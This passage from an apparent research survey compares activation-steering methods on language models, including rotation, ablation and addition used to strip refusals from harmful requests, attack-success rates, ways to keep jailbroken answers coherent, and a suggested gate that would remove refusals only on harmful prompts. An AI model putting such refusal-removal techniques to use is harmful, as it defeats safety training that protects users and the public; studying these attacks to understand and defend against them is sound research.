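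A clean comparison would edit the same number of layers at each depth and keep the total size of the edit the same relative to the activations. It would also use the same tokens, requests, judge and method of deriving the directions. Each depth would need to be tested at several strengths, because a single strength might be near the peak at one depth and past it at another.

Even then, researchers would have to decide where to measure the shift an edit causes. A shift from an early edit passes through more layers, which may magnify or shrink it, so two shifts that start out equal may differ after the last layer. Measuring the shift both at the edited layer and after the last one would help show whether depth matters apart from its effect on the shift's final size.

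### What each edit does to an activation

Addition, ablation and rotation can all turn an activation away from a direction, but they affect its length differently. In the table, the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the direction is (0, 1).

| Edit | Result | Length | Angle from the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 37° |
| Ablation | (3, 0) | 3 | 90° |
| Addition of 10 units against the direction | (3, -6) | 6.7 | 153° |
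| Addition of 10 units along the direction | (3, 14) | 14.3 | 12° |
| Rotation to 90° | (5, 0) | 5 | 90° |
| Rotation to 153° | (2.2, -4.5) | 5 | 153° |

Ablation never lengthens an activation, because it only removes a component. Addition can shorten or lengthen it, but adding a large enough vector always lengthens it. Rotation doesn't change the length.

Vu and Nguyen point out that these differences disappear because the model normalises the activation before the next layer uses it. After normalisation, (3, 0) and (5, 0) are identical, so addition and ablation are effectively rotations too. Ablation always turns the activation to 90° from the direction, and addition turns it by less than 180°.

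The length still matters because the residual stream keeps the unnormalised activation, and later layers add to it. Suppose a later layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the activation. This turns the ablated activation, with length 3, by 18°. It turns the rotated one, with length 5, by 11°, and the longest one in the table by only 4°. Later layers therefore have more influence after ablation than after a large addition. In the limit, this effect is why Taimeskhanov and colleagues could prove that extreme addition makes the token scores independent of the prompt.

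Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering limits the change further by rotating the activation only within a fixed plane. If the activation is (3, 4, 12) and the plane covers the first two numbers, a rotation can turn it into (5, 0, 12). The length stays at 13 and the third number doesn't change. They apply the rotation to the normalised copy that each attention or neural-network block reads, so it affects the residual stream only through what those blocks add.

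### How rotated models write

Vu and Nguyen tested rotation on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in 10-degree steps around a full circle. Five of the six mostly refused harmful requests in one part of the circle and complied in the opposite part. Gemma-2-9B followed the same trend but changed the least.

When all methods worked in the same plane, rotation and addition had identical success rates on every model according to the HarmBench classifier, from 62.5% to 87.5%, as one would expect if addition is a kind of rotation. Ablation did much worse, and on Llama-3.1-8B all three of its scores were exactly those of the unsteered model. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, found that ablation reliably removed refusals. Vu and Nguyen chose their directions automatically and acknowledge that choosing them by hand might have worked better, so their figures may understate ablation's effectiveness.

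Some of the successful answers in this comparison may have been broken. Under rotation, Llama-Guard labelled at least 99% of the answers harmful, far more than the HarmBench classifier did, and Llama-Guard has also labelled looping text harmful. The rotation plane contained both the activation and the refusal direction, so it changed from token to token, and Vu and Nguyen report that steering in such planes frequently produced gibberish.

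Vu and Nguyen measured the difference with perplexity, which is higher when the unsteered model assigns a text lower probability. For Gemma-2-9B, perplexity was 2.2 without steering. Depending on the angle, it ranged from 1.2 to 35.1 in the changing plane, but only from 2.1 to 2.3 in the fixed plane they recommend.

The values for Gemma-2-9B may have stayed steady mostly because the edit did little. Nguyen and colleagues later tested Angular Steering on the same model in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, and it succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests. Low perplexity isn't good evidence of coherence either, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Vu and Nguyen read the low values for compliant answers as a sign that safety training hides harmful text without making it unlikely, but loops or formulaic phrasing could also produce low values. They also had a model classify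 the answers as direct, indirect, redirecting or refusing, with no category for broken text.

When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, the two smallest models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Refusal phrases appeared at random in other languages, mostly Chinese for Qwen, even though the prompts were in English. A check for English refusal phrases would count many of these outputs as successful attacks. The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at all angles. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that are positively aligned with the refusal direction, gave lower and steadier perplexity.

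### Random planes and random pushes

Vu and Nguyen also rotated activations in planes chosen at random. Refusal hardly changed in five of the six models. Qwen2.5-3B behaved erratically, and many of its answers were incoherent or full of irrelevant content.

This seems to contradict Korznikov and colleagues, who got harmful compliance from random directions in every model they tested. The size of the edit probably explains the difference. A random plane in a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average 2/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so the part of the activation inside the plane is about 2.2% as long as the whole. Even a half turn, which reverses that part, moves the activation by only 4.4% of its length. In the first version of their study, Korznikov and colleagues used random pushes of 75% to 200% of the average activation length.

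The comparison isn't exact, because Vu and Nguyen edited many places in the model and Korznikov and colleagues edited one layer. But the disturbances differ so much in size that the two findings are compatible. Small random disturbances mostly leave refusal intact, while large ones sometimes disrupt it. The breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B under such a small disturbance remains unexplained.

### Limiting the side effects of an attack

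Nguyen and colleagues keep the length of the activation fixed. They choose the edit that least disturbs other directions the model uses heavily, among those that reach a given alignment with the target direction. On four models, this kind of edit retained up to 20% more task accuracy than addition at the same attack success rate.

Most of the advantage may come from preserving the activation's length. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a plain rotation toward the direction, which treats all other directions as equally important. Averaged over the strengths they tested, the two methods' success rates differed by at most about two percentage points on every model, and their task accuracy by at most half a point. On Qwen2.5-14B, the plain rotation scored slightly higher on both measures.

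These results concern accuracy on small sets of harmless questions. Nguyen and colleagues scored the harmful answers with the HarmBench classifier and measured perplexity, neither of which tests whether an answer is correct. Constrained edits may well do less damage to harmful answers too, but the study doesn't establish this.

### Stopping at a target

Experiments that steer models toward safe behaviour compare types of edit in more detail. Herbster and colleagues compared a uniform push with two edits that leave an activation alone if it already looks honest. They trained a simple classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, which gave them a direction u and a boundary m. For each token, they measured p, the position of the activation along u. The first edit moves activations below the boundary to a fixed target s:

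h' = h + (s - p)u, if p is below m

The second edit reflects these activations across the boundary, so p becomes 2m - p. Neither edit changes activations above the boundary. The table shows three tokens with the boundary at 2, the target at 5 and a uniform push of 4.

| Position before the edit | Uniform push | Move to target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
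| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The uniform push moves the third token to 8, although it was already on the honest side. If honest answers usually lie around 5, the push has moved the token out of its normal range for no benefit. The target edit leaves the third token unchanged but moves the second by 3.5, even though the second was only just below the boundary. The mirror edit moves the second token by only 1.

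For each method, Herbster and colleagues chose the setting that best restored the trait while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. Partly because of this rule, Llama-3.3-70B's coherence was similar under all three methods, at 87 to 89 out of 100 for honesty and 87 to 95 for compassion. The methods differed more in how sensitive they were to the choice of setting. Small changes in the layer or strength made the uniform push perform much worse, while the other two methods worked over a wider range.

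In ten-turn conversations steered toward compassion, coherence declined under the uniform push but not under the other two edits. Answers stayed coherent under all three edits in five-turn conversations steered toward honesty. The judge's definition of coherence covered only fluency, structure and grammar, so an off-topic answer could still have scored well.

Leaving some tokens unedited doesn't always protect capability. The target edit lowered Llama's benchmark scores when the aim was honesty, because the activations for ordinary exam questions lay near or below the boundary. The classifier was trained to separate honest from dishonest answers, and its training didn't determine where neutral text would fall. The mirror edit preserved the scores better, presumably because it moves activations near the boundary only slightly.

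### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues limited the edit to a small part of one layer. An attention layer consists of several parallel heads whose outputs add up to the layer's contribution to the residual stream. In both models they studied, three heads in a single layer contributed far more to all six personas than the others. When they switched off the most important heads in Qwen2.5-7B, the personas largely disappeared, but coherence and MMLU scores stayed the same.

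They then compared edits to these heads with edits to the residual stream and to the whole attention output. For each location, they calculated the average trait score it could reach with coherence at 80 or higher. This is fairer than comparing single strengths, because each location gets its own best balance between trait and coherence. When they induced the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, the three heads reached 60.7, while the residual stream reached 17.8 at the end of the layer and 29.6 just after attention.

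Editing the heads was best in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. All three exceptions on Llama involved inducing an undesirable trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination). For hallucination, editing the heads reached 38.5, while editing the residual stream after attention reached 56.3. Izawa and colleagues also found that when they induced such traits, editing the heads wasn't always the best way to preserve MMLU scores and instruction-following. They conclude that harmful answers involve more of the model than its style does.

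It is doubtful that the method would carry over to removing refusals, which Izawa and colleagues did not test. A humorous answer needs the same facts as a plain one, so changing the style may be enough, but to give a harmful answer, the model must also accept the request and supply the content. In two larger models with different designs, the important heads were spread over several layers, so the edit may also be harder to confine as models grow.

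### Strength that varies by token

The edits that Herbster and colleagues use either change a token or leave it alone. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gate that varies continuously. A classifier at each layer estimates how much an activation resembles those from toxic sentences and gives a value g between 0 and 1. Combined with activation addition, the edit is:

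h' = h + gαv

If the full push has length 10, a token with g = 0.95 gets a push of 9.5, and one with g = 0.05 gets a push of 0.5. The researchers trained the classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences.

They tested the gate on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each method, they chose the setting that reduced toxicity the most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the toxicity score of the answers was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with ordinary addition and 9.8% with the gate. The gate also helped on the other two models and with two other steering methods.

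Perplexity on Wikipedia is weak evidence of how readable the steered answers are, because the gate stays mostly closed on harmless text. The test therefore largely measures the original model.

In one example from the paper, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, a topic they chose to avoid printing offensive text. Ordinary addition turned a story about an old man in a forest into text about programming, while the gated version continued the story normally. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated version avoided bananas and stopped making sense, writing that the monkey lived in a file and went to another file.

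If someone used a similar gate to remove refusals, it would apply the steering only to harmful requests. Answers to harmless questions would stay intact, but answers to harmful requests could be as damaged as under ordinary steering.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Research from 2026 found that this reasoning partly counteracts steering of refusal, possibly because it becomes part of the context. If the model has already written that a request is dangerous, the edit has to overcome that text as well as the model's initial tendency to refuse.

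Reasoning could make a steered model's answers more or less coherent. It gives the model a chance to return to the question after a bad sentence, but it also adds many tokens at which the model could start repeating itself.

### Which patterns hold across models

The advantage of selective edits over uniform ones has the broadest support. Vu and Nguyen, Herbster and colleagues, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues all found it, together covering ten models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The three teams used different edits and steered different behaviours, so the result is unlikely to depend on a detail of one method. But all ten models come from Meta, Alibaba or Google. Only Vu and Nguyen steered refusal, and their evidence for better coherence is mainly lower perplexity. A selective edit would therefore probably leave more of the harmful answers readable, but the three teams did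 not show this directly.

The advantage of preserving an activation's length is also fairly well supported. Nguyen and colleagues found it on four models, and the geometry gives a reason to expect it. Vu and Nguyen's results suggest that the choice of plane matters too, since rotation in the changing plane produced gibberish even though it preserved the length.

The other patterns are much less certain. The sharp drop in late layers comes from one model and one request, and the greater fragility of small models under rotation comes from two models. The main comparisons of head-level edits cover two models, and only for personas. The differences that Cao and colleagues found between groups of layers may be real, but the groups had different numbers of layers, so we can't tell how much depth contributes.
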